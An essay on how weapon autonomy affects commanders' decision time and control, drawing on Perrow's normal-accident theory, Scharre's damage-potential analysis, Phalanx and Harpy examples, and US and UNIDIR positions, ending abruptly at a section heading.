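# How weapon autonomy affects decision time and commanders' control over outcomes

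## How autonomy enters a weapon, and what slack and control mean

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has switched it on, selects and engages targets without a person choosing each one. Warships have carried guns that can do this for more than four decades, and several armed forces are now developing drones that do something similar over land. Much of the public argument concerns law and morality, but commanders have the more practical worry of whether they will have time to notice that something has gone wrong and whether they can still do anything about it. Autonomy affects both the time they have and their ability to intervene, and people who have studied it disagree about whether it increases or reduces them.

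### One engagement, step by step

On 30 January 2024 the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen, launched a cruise missile that came within about a nautical mile of the US destroyer Gravely in the Red Sea before the ship shot it down with Phalanx, a radar-guided gun for last-ditch defence. A senior defense official confirmed this but declined to explain why the ship's longer-range weapons had not stopped the missile earlier (Military Times, *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*, 2024). Carl Schuster, a former US Navy captain, estimated that the missile was perhaps four seconds from impact (Lendon, *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*). US Central Command did not specify whether the Houthis had aimed at Gravely (The Maritime Executive, *Houthi Missile Got Within a Mile of a U.S. Navy Destroyer*, 2024). Crews still face this kind of attack.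 The destroyer Spruance destroyed four anti-ship cruise missiles and twelve drones on its 2026 deployment to the Middle East (Bahtic, *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East*, 2026).

Such an engagement has five steps. A sensor detects an object, and a person or machine identifies it. The next steps are the decision to shoot or hold, the firing, and an assessment of whether the shot worked and whether the ship needs to fire again.

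The US Navy's fact sheet on the Phalanx gun, *MK 15* (2021), lists search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment among the functions the gun performs by itself. An older US Department of Defense sheet, *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, adds "cease fire", so the gun can also stop shooting by itself.

The words "identify" and "decide" overstate what the gun does. Schraagen explains in *Bounded Autonomy* that the gun compares what its radar picks up with a profile, which includes criteria such as angle of approach and speed. Operators set the upper and lower limits for these criteria, and the gun shoots at whatever fits, including friendly objects. People made their decision earlier, when they set the limits and switched the gun on, and that decision covered anything that might later fit the profile.

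A navy can also hand a step back to a person without changing the gun or its ammunition. *Last line of defense*, a page by the manufacturer, RTX, describes control stations on the newer Block 1B version where operators track and identify a target by eye before the gun engages. Lendon does not say whether Gravely's crew was operating its gun this way.

### Three types of human control

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Scharre (2016) sorts these arrangements by what happens between one machine action and the next. In semi-autonomous operation, the machine performs a task, then stops and waits for a person to approve the next one. In supervised autonomous operation, it continues unless the person watching it intervenes. In fully autonomous operation, nobody can watch and intervene while it works, and people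 learn the results afterwards. Military writers often describe these as having a human "in", "on" and "out of" the loop.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has selected or approved. A supervised autonomous weapon, such as Phalanx in its automatic mode, selects its own targets while a person watches and can stop it. Schraagen stresses that the gun still selects the targets, so a person's ability to override it does not make it semi-autonomous.

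The main difficulty is deciding what counts as "selecting" a target. Scharre compares two weapons that destroy radars by homing in on them. HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes, so its crew has to launch it at a known or likely radar. Harpy, a loitering munition, can circle over an area for more than two and a half hours looking for a target, so its crew needs only a rough idea of where radars might be. Scharre counts HARM as semi-autonomous and Harpy as fully autonomous. Schraagen points out that both follow parameters that people programmed, and that the distinction depends on whether those people had one specific target in mind or a whole class of targets. This small difference affects what a crew can judge before launch. A HARM crew can consider whether the particular radar stands in the middle of a town, while a Harpy crew can only consider whether attacking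 radars in that region is acceptable in general.

In practice, the line is even less clear. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, imagines a brigade sending a drone swarm against a particular tank formation, which has scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether anybody has chosen the tanks the drones then look for. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) puts "last mile targeting" in a separate category, where AI steers a weapon that has only limited autonomy or has lost its link to the operator. A weapon can also move between types. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* criticizes the official US definitions for this reason, since many existing weapons satisfy several of them depending on their operating mode. It is therefore usually safer to describe how a crew is using a weapon than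 to assign the weapon a single type.

Scharre wrote in 2016 that autonomous weapons generally did not exist, which is hard to reconcile with his own example of the Harpy. The claim is also out of date. Schraagen cites a 2023 New Scientist report that Ukraine was using drones in an autonomous attack mode against military objects.

### Clever software is a separate matter

A weapon's autonomy doesn't depend on how sophisticated its software is. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) mention in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that some people classify landmines as autonomous weapons. A simple landmine has a trigger but no software, and nobody supervises it. A drone with the best image recognition available would still be only semi-autonomous if it radioed a picture of each target to a remote operator and waited for an answer. Scharre makes this point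 explicitly, partly because people tend to call simple devices "automatic" and reserve "autonomous" for machines that learn. Phalanx and its Dutch counterpart Goalkeeper date from the 1970s and use no AI. In Schraagen's view, teaching them to tell friend from foe might make them more intelligent but hardly more autonomous.

The kind of software does affect whether anyone can tell what it will do. Engineers can write the rules by hand, for example telling the software to treat an object as a threat if it approaches above a set speed and between two set angles. Other people can read those rules. In machine learning, engineers instead give a program a large set of examples, such as images with the tanks labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Nobody writes a rule describing what a tank looks like, so although the finished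 model may recognise tanks very well, even its designers may struggle to explain how. Scharre calls such systems a black box for this reason. Armed forces are now building targeting software this way. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a policy paper from cep, reports that Ukraine's defence minister confirmed in March 2026 that his country trains targeting models on real battlefield data.

Many of these models never go into a weapon. A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions but does not fire. Blanchard and Bruun, who work at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, place autonomous weapons and decision-support systems on a simplified targeting cycle with four phases. Commanders set goals, staffs develop target lists and choose the means of attack, a unit carries out the mission, and someone assesses the result. Autonomous weapons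 belong only to the third phase, while decision-support systems can appear in several. If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a target, an attack can follow at once, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system has no effect until a person acts on it.

That person is a safeguard only if they check the machine's recommendations. Blanchard and Bruun warn that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, can reduce the human to a passive approver. Scharre notes in a footnote that his account of semi-autonomous control assumes operators know enough to make an informed decision. If an officer approves every recommendation within a second or two, the system works much like an autonomous weapon, even though the officer is formally in the loop. The human role may also shrink by design. US targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026,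 describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. In Scharre's terms, that would move people from in the loop to on the loop.

### Slack and tight coupling

Slack is spare time and freedom of action between the steps of a process that lets people notice and correct errors. The idea entered the debate on weapons from research on industrial accidents, especially the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow. His book *Normal Accidents* contrasts loosely coupled systems, which have slack, with tightly coupled ones, where each step follows so fast or so rigidly that little slack remains. Perrow lists what to look for, but the military examples below are not his.

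| Feature of tight coupling | A ship under missile attack | A looser case |
|---|---|---|
| The process cannot wait | The missile arrives within seconds, whatever the crew does | Staff who doubt their intelligence about a bridge can put the air strike off for a day |
| The steps have a fixed order | The gun must track before it can aim, and fire before it can assess | A patrol can search a row of houses in any order |
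| There is one method, with few substitutes | By Lendon's account the ship's defensive missiles engage at eight miles or more; closer in, the gun is nearly all that remains | A company that finds a bridge down can look for a ford |
| Supplies, equipment and people are short | 1,550 rounds at 4,500 a minute last about 20 seconds | A garrison can send for more |

Time dependence matters most in this list. AHRQ's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of Perrow's book by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes it as a process that must finish within a certain period once it starts. Whether that period is short depends on the people involved. A *Book Review* of Perrow on an Ohio University site suggests measuring it against human thinking time, which seems right, because ten minutes gives a gun crew plenty of time to decide but a cabinet almost none.

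Perrow also distinguishes buffers that designers build in from those that exist by luck. Tightly coupled systems have to rely on designed buffers, such as a destroyer's layers of defence, which start with long-range missiles and end with the gun. On Gravely, the gun worked as the last layer. Loosely coupled operations also get some of their safety from luck. For example, a gunner may happen to know that the map reference he has just received is a school, and ask about it.

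The gunner needs time to ask the question and the authority to hold fire until an answer comes. Scharre's account of slack includes both time between interactions and room for people to use judgement, bend or break rules, or change how the system behaves. A crew can have one without the other. When a Harpy is in the air for two and a half hours, its crew has plenty of time to realise that launching it was a mistake, but may have no means of recalling it. On Gravely, the crew was short of time because of the incoming missile, and would have had the same four seconds with a hand-aimed gun.

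Perrow calls an accident "normal" when it results from how the system is built rather than from one faulty part or person. For this to happen, the system must be tightly coupled and also complex, in the sense that no single operator can immediately foresee what an action will lead to. Small failures then combine in ways nobody expected, faster than anyone can work out what is happening.

### Predicting and correcting

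Control can mean many things in the military. Scharre defines an operator as having effective control while the machine behaves as the operator intends. To keep control, operators must be able to predict what the machine will do where they plan to use it, including the conditions under which it will fail, so that they can avoid using it in those conditions. They must also be able to correct it when it still errs.

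Perrow's two properties correspond fairly well to these two abilities. Complexity makes prediction harder, and tight coupling makes correction harder. The ability to correct depends on two periods of time. Decision time is the time a person has to judge an engagement before they must approve, refuse or stop it. Corrective time runs from the start of a failure until a person has stopped or corrected it, including the time they take to realise something is wrong.

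When operators can do little to correct a weapon, they have to predict what it will do. Nobody corrects a landmine once it is in the ground, so whoever lays it needs to know who will walk there. The Phalanx crew can shut their gun off, but hardly within a burst of two or three seconds, so they depend on the profile being simple enough to foresee what will set it off. Scharre says that a complex system may behave predictably and safely under most conditions, but nobody can verify that it will under all of them, so operators are unsure where its limits are. For example, when eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line, a failure that testing had not revealed.

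People who start from this common ground hold three different views of what autonomy does. The first is Scharre's argument that autonomy removes the slack in which people catch errors, so a failing weapon can do more harm before anyone stops it. The second is that fast machines that follow their instructions give commanders more control over what happens. The Pentagon makes a similar claim in NDTV's report, saying that its AI tools keep commanders "in charge of every decision". The third is that training, design and organisation determine how much slack and control people keep. A precursor of this view appears in *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a reply to Perrow from safety engineering.

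## The view that autonomy removes the slack that contains accidents

Perrow's theory of normal accidents entered the debate on autonomous weapons through work on nuclear weapons. John Borrie (2014), who worked at UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute in Geneva, applied the theory to nuclear weapons in *A Limit to Safety*. That same autumn, he gave a talk in New York on what catastrophic accidents in complex systems imply for human control of weapons. Scharre cites the talk in his 2016 study, which leaves moral questions aside, and thanks Borrie for his comments. Scharre is a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons. Two months after the study appeared, Borrie (2016), in *Unintentional risks*, defined such risks as those that arise when autonomous weapons do not behave as their designers and operators intend.

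Proponents of this view argue that a complex system will sometimes fail in a way that nobody foresaw. People can usually keep such a failure small if they have time to notice it and are free to depart from procedure. An autonomous weapon reduces both the time and the freedom, because it moves on to the next target without waiting for anyone and cannot depart from its instructions. It may fail no more often than an ordinary weapon, perhaps less, but a failure can do far more harm before anyone stops it.

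The claim about unforeseen failures is the easiest to support. Scharre cites estimates that software typically contains 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, and that rigorous testing has sometimes cut this to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter runs on more than 20 million lines, so even at the lower rate it would have between 2,000 and 10,000 errors. NASA reduced the space shuttle's code to zero errors, but this took teams of engineers a great deal of work for only about 500,000 lines. Most errors are probably harmless by themselves, but they can combine to cause failures, and testers cannot try every state that a large program might get into.

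An incident from the Kosovo war shows how people can contain a failure. On 17 April 1999, two American F-15E aircraft went to attack a mobile radar in Serbia. One launched a weapon at coordinates from the air operations centre, and an officer on board steered it using a camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. People who later reviewed the crew's tape found nothing on it that was clearly a radar.

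The officer could intervene without knowing why the coordinates were wrong, because he could see the church and had nine seconds and a working control link. A satellite-guided bomb that couldn't be called off would have continued to the same coordinates. Such a bomb isn't autonomous, since people chose its target, so commanders can lose slack without autonomy. Autonomy also removes the person's choice of the particular target.

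UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) adds that handing decisions to machines can leave operators less able to correct small failures before they grow, and can hide how the parts of a system affect each other. In a later interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Scharre explained why human freedom to interpret orders is valuable. A commander can tell soldiers to defend themselves but not to start a war, and trust them to work out what that means on the spot. He doubts that AI systems would understand the consequences in the same way, though he allows that they might. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, used the same kind of freedom in 1983 when he reported a missile alarm as a malfunction.

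### Three Mile Island

The textbook example of a normal accident began early on 28 March 1979 at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that supplied cooling water. The turbines stopped automatically and emergency pumps started up, but somebody had left valves closed on the emergency lines, so no water got through. The reactor shut itself down, but its core kept producing heat. A relief valve opened to let off the rising pressure and then stuck open, 13 seconds after the sequence began.

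A second later, an operator noticed that the emergency pumps were running. He missed two lights showing that the valves on their lines were closed. A maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why he missed the other. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valves and open them, and about two hours and 20 minutes to discover that the relief valve was stuck. The control room's light for that valve showed only that the power used to open it had gone off, so the operators assumed that the valve had shut. Meanwhile, about a third of the reactor's cooling water escaped. The engineers eventually brought the plant under control and nobody died, but the cleanup cost about $1 billion.

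The breakdown developed in 13 seconds, but the operators took eight minutes to correct one fault and 140 minutes to correct the other. The control room had some 2,000 alarms, and according to UNIDIR the operators disbelieved some readings because the readings did not fit their idea of how the plant could work. Scharre, following Perrow, concludes that it would be wrong to call their actions human error, since they could not have known better. He gives the Apollo 13 spacecraft as a similar case. The crew had heard a bang and felt a jolt, but they and the ground controllers still needed 17 minutes to trace the fault.

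The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island put more of the blame on the operators. It agreed that equipment failures had started the accident and had made it harder for staff to recognise the state of the plant. But it also found that the operators were poorly trained and that their wrong actions had turned a minor incident into a serious one. One of these actions makes the accident harder to use as an argument against automation. The plant had pumps for replacing the lost water, and the operators did not leave them running. If they had, the accident would have remained a minor inconvenience.

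So the operators had hours of slack, but some of what they did in that time made things worse. Scharre accepts that people who do not understand a system can aggravate a failure, which suggests that time helps only if people can tell what is wrong. His case is stronger for weapons than for reactors, however. A reactor's operators can't simply switch it off and think, because the core stays hot. A person supervising an attack drone can usually stop it from firing and look for the cause afterwards. With a weapon that defends against an incoming missile, though, stopping may be as dangerous as carrying on.

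### Damage potential

Scharre's concept of damage potential makes the argument easier to apply to particular weapons. Damage potential is the harm a failing weapon can do before corrective action takes effect or its ammunition runs out. It depends on what the weapon fires and at what kind of target, how fast it fires, how many rounds it carries, how far it can travel, and how long people take to stop it. A bomber carrying 40,000 pounds of bombs has a much higher damage potential than a small drone armed with a pistol, even if both are fully autonomous.

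A hypothetical weapon carries eight rounds and fires one every ten seconds, starting at time zero. A fault makes it select the wrong target every time. If an operator must approve each shot and recognises the first error when it happens, the weapon makes one wrong engagement. If a supervisor needs 45 seconds to notice the problem and stop the weapon, it makes five, at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 seconds. If nobody has a link to the weapon, it fires all eight rounds, the last at 70 seconds.

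For a weapon that fires without waiting for approval, the number of wrong engagements is the smaller of M and ⌊T/s⌋ + 1, where M is the number of rounds, T is the corrective time in seconds, s is the time between shots in seconds, and the brackets mean rounding down. The table adds a faster version of the weapon, a quicker supervisor and a careless operator.

| Human control | Wrong engagements, one shot every 10 seconds | Wrong engagements, one shot every 2 seconds |
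|---|---|---|
| Operator approves each shot and recognises the first error | 1 | 1 |
| Operator approves every shot without checking | 8 | 8 |
| Supervisor needs 5 seconds to stop the weapon | 1 | 3 |
| Supervisor needs 45 seconds to stop the weapon | 5 | 8 |
| No link | 8 | 8 |

The faster weapon uses up its ammunition in 14 seconds, so a supervisor who needs 45 seconds to react cannot prevent any of the harm, and neither can an operator who approves everything. Estimating the harm therefore requires knowing how fast the weapon fires and how quickly the person in or on the loop can actually recognise a mistake, as well as whether such a person is present.

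Scharre makes his own comparison of weapons that attack radars. He supposes that they all have the same faulty homing device, which mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. A HARM flies only a short way towards a place the crew has chosen, so it can do unintended damage only if something it shouldn't hit happens to be in its field of view. If that happens, the crew can stop launching more. A Harpy also carries just one warhead, but it searches a wide area for a long time, so it is more likely to find something it shouldn't hit.

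Scharre then imagines two drones, one semi-autonomous and one fully autonomous, that each carry several missiles, return to base and are equally likely to develop a fault. If one of the semi-autonomous drone's missiles goes astray, its operators can refuse to approve its next attack. The fully autonomous drone could stay in the air for 8 to 24 hours, roam over thousands of miles and keep attacking the wrong targets until it had no missiles left.

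The comparison is convincing for the drones but a little muddled for the munitions. Scharre says that the Harpy has a higher damage potential than HARM, but each can destroy only one wrong target. The Harpy's longer search is still a good reason to worry, because it makes finding a wrong target more likely, but it doesn't increase the amount of harm the weapon can do.

A drone that comes back also creates a risk even when it works correctly. Launching a Harpy is already a decision to use force, whereas a commander might send an armed drone on patrol during a crisis hoping that nothing will happen. If a fully autonomous drone then attacked a genuine enemy radar, it could start a war that its owner had not decided to start. In a footnote credited to Borrie, Scharre compares an autonomous weapon that has stopped responding to commands to a mad guard dog, because even without firing it could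 close off an area much as a minefield does.

Scharre's remedy is to have a person approve each engagement wherever possible. C-RAM, an American system for shooting down rockets and mortar rounds, already works this way. It tracks friendly aircraft and automatically marks the sky around them as a no-fire area, but a person must confirm that the target is a rocket or mortar round before it fires. Scharre likens this person, who keeps one bad engagement from automatically leading to another, to the circuit breakers that stock exchanges use to halt trading when prices fall too fast. US regulators pursued such breakers after the flash crash of 2010. He pointed out again in the 80,000 Hours interview that nobody can call a time-out in a war, and his 2016 study concludes that armed forces will have to set up their own fail-safe measures.

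In April 2026 ARI, an American policy group, applied the argument to machine learning. It argues that trained models can give wrong outputs with high confidence and no warning in unfamiliar conditions, unlike the rule-based software in older weapons such as Patriot, a US air-defence system, and that operators who are short of time approve a system's decisions without properly checking them. ARI therefore wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with exemptions for urgent defence and waivers for commanders.

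ARI presents the five-second figure as a bare minimum, and it is hard to defend as anything more. It rests partly on a laboratory study of how long drivers of automated cars need to understand a traffic situation. ARI also writes that the difference between automatic and manual operation loses its meaning when an operator has ten seconds or less, which seems to count against a minimum of five.

### How well the argument stands up

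One objection is that nobody has a good way to measure coupling. Perrow's list of features helps people describe a system, but it sets no threshold for tight coupling, and an analyst who already knows about an accident will be tempted to judge the system tightly coupled. Specialists also use the term differently. UNIDIR describes machine-learning systems as tightly coupled on the grounds that a single trained network is largely opaque, which sounds more like complexity in Perrow's terms.

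Damage potential avoids much of this difficulty because seconds, rounds and miles can all be measured. An armed force could use exercises to find out how long its supervisors take to stop a faulty weapon. If they reliably stopped it before the second shot, the argument would be wrong about that weapon.

The claim that accidents are inevitable is harder to test. If a system has run safely for 20 years, a believer can still say that its accident is yet to come. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes a critique by Shrivastava and colleagues, who picture safety measures as slices of cheese with moving holes. Eventually the holes line up and an accident gets through, but that may happen long after the system would have been scrapped. In that case, the critics write, "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes".

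That seems right, so the danger depends on how often failures happen. Scharre cites the physicist Richard Feynman's observation that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at about 1 in 100, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. In fact, it lost Columbia fewer than 100 missions after losing Challenger.

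Scharre replies that even rare failures have many chances to occur in military use. A weapon that wrongly attacks a friendly aircraft in one out of 10,000 encounters would do so 100 times in a million encounters. US Patriot batteries may have had millions of chances to observe friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when they shot down two. This is a good answer for weapons in heavy use, but a commander can't use it to work out the failure rate of a new weapon. Scharre says that nobody can predict such rates accurately for complex systems.

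Another group of critics points to organisations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents, such as air traffic control centres and the crews of aircraft carriers. Researchers explain this record with high reliability theory, which credits constant training, attention to near misses and a shared concern for safety. The US Navy, for example, lost 16 submarines for reasons other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced a strict programme called SUBSAFE, and by 2003 it had lost only one more, which the programme had not certified.

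Scharre doubts that every armed force could do this for every autonomous weapon. UNIDIR adds that commanders have aims besides safety. A commander might keep radio silence to surprise the enemy, even though this prevents operators from watching the weapon and shutting it down. Operators' good habits will also do less to keep a weapon safe if it works mostly out of their sight.

According to Williams and Yampolskiy, Shrivastava and colleagues try to reconcile the two theories by arguing that an organisation may start out highly reliable, but its staff gradually find short cuts and drift away from the written procedures. Nothing goes wrong for years, until an emergency requires everybody to act in close coordination and they are no longer prepared for it. This is plausible, but it doesn't make either theory much easier to refute. A defender of high reliability can still say that any organisation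 that has an accident had already stopped being reliable.

The most serious objection is that people make mistakes too. In the worked example, the weapon with no link makes eight wrong engagements each time it fails, and the carefully supervised weapon makes one. If the weapon with no link failed less than an eighth as often as the supervised one, it would make fewer wrong engagements overall. Scharre concedes that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control, but he gives no failure rates for either kind, so it remains unclear which would make fewer wrong engagements.

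He answers that averages are not all that matters, because eight mistakes in 70 seconds can do damage that eight mistakes over several years would not, especially during a crisis. Identical weapons can also all make the same mistake, whereas different people tend to make different ones. Williams and Yampolskiy similarly argue that the danger comes from the amount of harm rather than from new kinds of failure, since a machine built to kill is more dangerous in an accident than one that does harm only when it malfunctions.

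UNIDIR and Scharre draw different conclusions from human error. Scharre believes that a well-trained person working with a machine will usually do better than either alone. UNIDIR thinks such teams are not enough to prevent lethal accidents, because a human backup makes a system more complicated and may encourage everyone else to take more risks. The person may also be blamed for a machine they could neither understand nor control. UNIDIR therefore considers prohibiting autonomous weapons, or suspending their development until governments agree on safety standards, though it admits that the prospects for this were poor in 2016.

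Scharre would allow more autonomy. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that can fire on their own under human supervision, and he accepts that they need them when missiles arrive faster than people can respond. These systems protect ships, bases and vehicles where people are present and can physically disable the weapon, and they fire at objects and vehicles rather than directly at people. He sees much less reason to build weapons that search for targets while out of contact with anyone. He expects some of them to fail eventually, so he thinks only a very great military need would justify the risk.

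## The view that autonomy gives commanders more control

A group of government experts has met in Geneva since 2017 to discuss autonomous weapons, and some delegations want rules that guarantee a minimum of human control. The United States has argued that such rules would focus on the wrong issue. It thinks the priority should be ensuring that force does what commanders intend, and that autonomy often helps with this. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US working paper for the talks, sets out the case.

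Some proponents of this view distinguish between controlling a weapon and exercising judgement over the use of force. An operator who approves every strike by reflex may control the weapon completely but exercises no judgement. People can also give up control and still get the outcome they want. For example, a US Air Force system takes over an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. The pilot briefly loses control but avoids a crash.

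### Carrying out a commander's intent

American officials point to guided weapons that already carry out their users' intentions better than older weapons did. According to the United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), US aircraft flew hundreds of sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. Hellfire and Javelin missiles also home in on targets an operator has identified. These examples show the value of precision, but they are weak evidence for autonomous weapons because a person chose each target and the weapon only had to reach it.

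The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) addresses the harder case of fully fledged autonomous weapons. A commander who expects rocket attacks may activate a system that shoots down whatever rockets arrive, or a commander may lay anti-tank mines in a mountain pass. The paper suggests that a weapon able to pick out enemy forces entering an area could be more discriminating than a minefield or an artillery barrage. The comparison is fair because a commander who wants to close the pass may otherwise use one of those. But the weapon would be more discriminating only if it consistently selected the right targets, as the paper accepts.

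In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, starts his argument from the failings of the soldiers autonomous weapons might replace. He cites a 2006 report by the US Surgeon General's Office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated non-combatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging property needlessly. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so as those with low levels. Just under 10% said their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish its mission, so commanders already lacked full control over their troops.

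Engineers can build a machine without anger, fear or a wish for revenge. Arkin adds that it need not have "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. He says this probably contributed to the US cruiser Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Machines also don't get tired or distracted. A machine could therefore carry out a commander's clear, lawful order more faithfully than a frightened young soldier.

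Arkin doesn't claim that anyone has built such a machine. He lists several unsolved problems, including how to turn the laws of war into something a computer can use and how to make the machine tell combatants from civilians. His later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, describes a prototype that his laboratory had tested only in simulation. He thinks machines could eventually outperform soldiers in narrow, well-defined situations, "but not soon and not easily", and supports a moratorium until they meet international standards.

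Arkin's survey figures show how badly people can behave, but they don't measure how well a machine would do. A machine without anger could still mistake a farmer for a fighter. His list of possible causes of war crimes also includes unclear orders and pressure to produce a high body count. Replacing soldiers with machines would do little to fix either problem, and an obedient machine might carry out a bad order more thoroughly than a soldier would.

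The argument therefore depends on the weapon behaving as its commander expects. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 6, No. 10*, a disarmament group's bulletin on the Geneva talks, criticised the United States for assuming that it will. The United States would presumably reply that Pentagon policy requires realistic testing, including against an enemy's possible countermeasures. The policy also requires operators who understand the weapon's limits and displays that trained operators can readily understand. These are sensible ways to make a weapon predictable, but requiring them doesn't prove that they work, especially for weapons that use machine learning.

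A weapon can do exactly what its commander told it to do and still produce a result the commander no longer wants. The Pentagon defines an unintended engagement as a use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend to attack. American officials explained in 2018 that this can include an attack on an authorised target if the facts have changed since the authorisation, for example because the two sides have agreed a ceasefire.

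A commander controls execution if the weapon follows its instructions, and controls outcomes if the result is one the commander wants under the circumstances that actually arise. The arguments from precision and from the absence of fear mostly concern execution. For the commander to control outcomes as well, either the instructions must cover whatever happens later or someone must be able to change them.

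Pentagon policy requires weapons to complete their engagements within the time that commanders and operators intend, or else to stop or request further instructions. Requesting instructions requires a working communications link, while stopping after a set time does not. Commanders can also limit in advance what a weapon may attack and where. UNIDIR's *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) counts such limits as forms of control, alongside human intervention during use.

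### More time for the larger decision

The United States' *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) gives the example of a base under mortar fire. A common response is to shell the place the mortar rounds came from, and the commander will want to do it quickly because more people may die with every minute of delay. But if an automatic gun is shooting the rounds down, the commander has time to find out what else is near the enemy mortar before firing back. This may be the best argument that autonomy increases control, because the extra time is spent on the decision to fire back, which is more likely to kill civilians than shooting down mortar rounds.

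Automation gives the person watching the gun no more time to decide on each interception, because the rounds still arrive as fast as before, but it leaves more time to decide on the counter-attack. Proponents and critics of autonomy can therefore disagree about whether automation at the same base has given people more time, depending on whose time they count.

The same argument applies to routine staff work. The United States reported in 2018 that planners had software that could estimate civilian harm in minutes, a task that once took hours or days, and that the Pentagon was using AI to search drone video so that analysts could concentrate on harder questions. In principle, operators who no longer have to perform basic tasks can pay more attention to the wider situation.

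Autonomy gives commanders more control only if the automated part is reliable enough that nobody needs to keep checking it. A gun that lets half the mortar rounds through gives the commander little extra time to decide how to respond. Officers also have to use the saved time for judgement. If software lets a staff plan an attack in a tenth of the time, but the staff then plans ten times as many attacks, each attack gets no more thought than before.

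People who rely on automation may also stop checking for problems themselves. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes flight-simulator experiments in which participants used a very good but imperfect automated system. They tended to miss problems that the system did not point out, and to trust it even when their training suggested that the aircraft might be in danger. Michael Horowitz later oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote its policy on autonomous weapons. Interviewing him in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Schneider says the real risk is less killer drones than generals who trust their dashboards too much. That would reverse the argument, because the senior people whom automation was supposed to free for careful judgement would defer to it instead.

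### A machine that can afford to wait

A soldier who sees someone raise what may be a rifle has to weigh the chance of killing a civilian against the chance of dying. A commander may order the soldier to hold fire until he is sure, but cannot count on him to obey if he thinks he is about to be shot. Arkin argues that a robot, having no life to protect, could wait until it had identified the person properly, even if the delay might get it destroyed, and so "truly assume risk on behalf of the noncombatant".

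American officials make a similar point about patrols. Troops who run into an ambush have to shoot back immediately, which leaves little time for precautions. If they send a robot or a remotely piloted aircraft ahead, they may discover the enemy from a safe distance and have time to consider what to do. The officials call this "tactical patience".

The argument is appealing because an expendable machine gives commanders an option they may lack with soldiers, which is to hold fire until the target is clear. But the argument holds only if the commander is willing to lose the machine, which is easier with a cheap drone than with an expensive armoured vehicle. Someone must also have programmed the machine to hold fire when a target is uncertain, and the machine must be able to detect that uncertainty. There must also be nobody it protects who will die if it waits. A ship's gun cannot let a possible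 missile come closer to confirm what it is, because the crew could die even if the gun is expendable.

A more basic problem is that most of the benefit comes from keeping people out of danger, which doesn't require autonomy. A remotely piloted aircraft is just as expendable as an autonomous one, and its operator can wait just as patiently from a safe distance. The American example includes remotely piloted aircraft. Autonomy adds a benefit only where a remote operator cannot see well enough, react fast enough or maintain a link to the machine.

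### When nobody can steer the weapon

An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, as both sides in Ukraine do. A drone with no autonomy may then keep flying without guidance, crash, or return home if it can still navigate. A drone that can recognise the tank its operator pointed out before the link failed can finish the attack. In that case autonomy preserves some of the commander's control, because the drone hits the chosen target rather than whatever lies at the end of its flight path.

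The strength of this argument depends on what would happen without the autonomous weapon. A weapon that can steer itself towards the chosen target is clearly an improvement over an unguided one that an army would have fired anyway. It may not be an improvement over a drone that abandons the attack and flies home. The commander may then lose a chance to destroy the tank, but avoids the risk that the drone will hit a school bus instead.

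The jamming that stops an operator from steering the drone also stops him from calling it off. He therefore has to be confident that the drone will still recognise the right tank if the tank moves behind a barn or another vehicle drives in front of it. If the drone loses the tank and starts looking for another, nobody will have chosen the new target.

Armed forces can also use automation to protect the communications link. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that networks could repair themselves after jamming or physical attacks, and that long-endurance aircraft could replace lost satellite connections. They are writing about nuclear command, and they describe many such ideas as speculative. If these measures worked for drones, they would help commanders without requiring them to give up the ability to intervene.

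### Keeping up with a faster enemy

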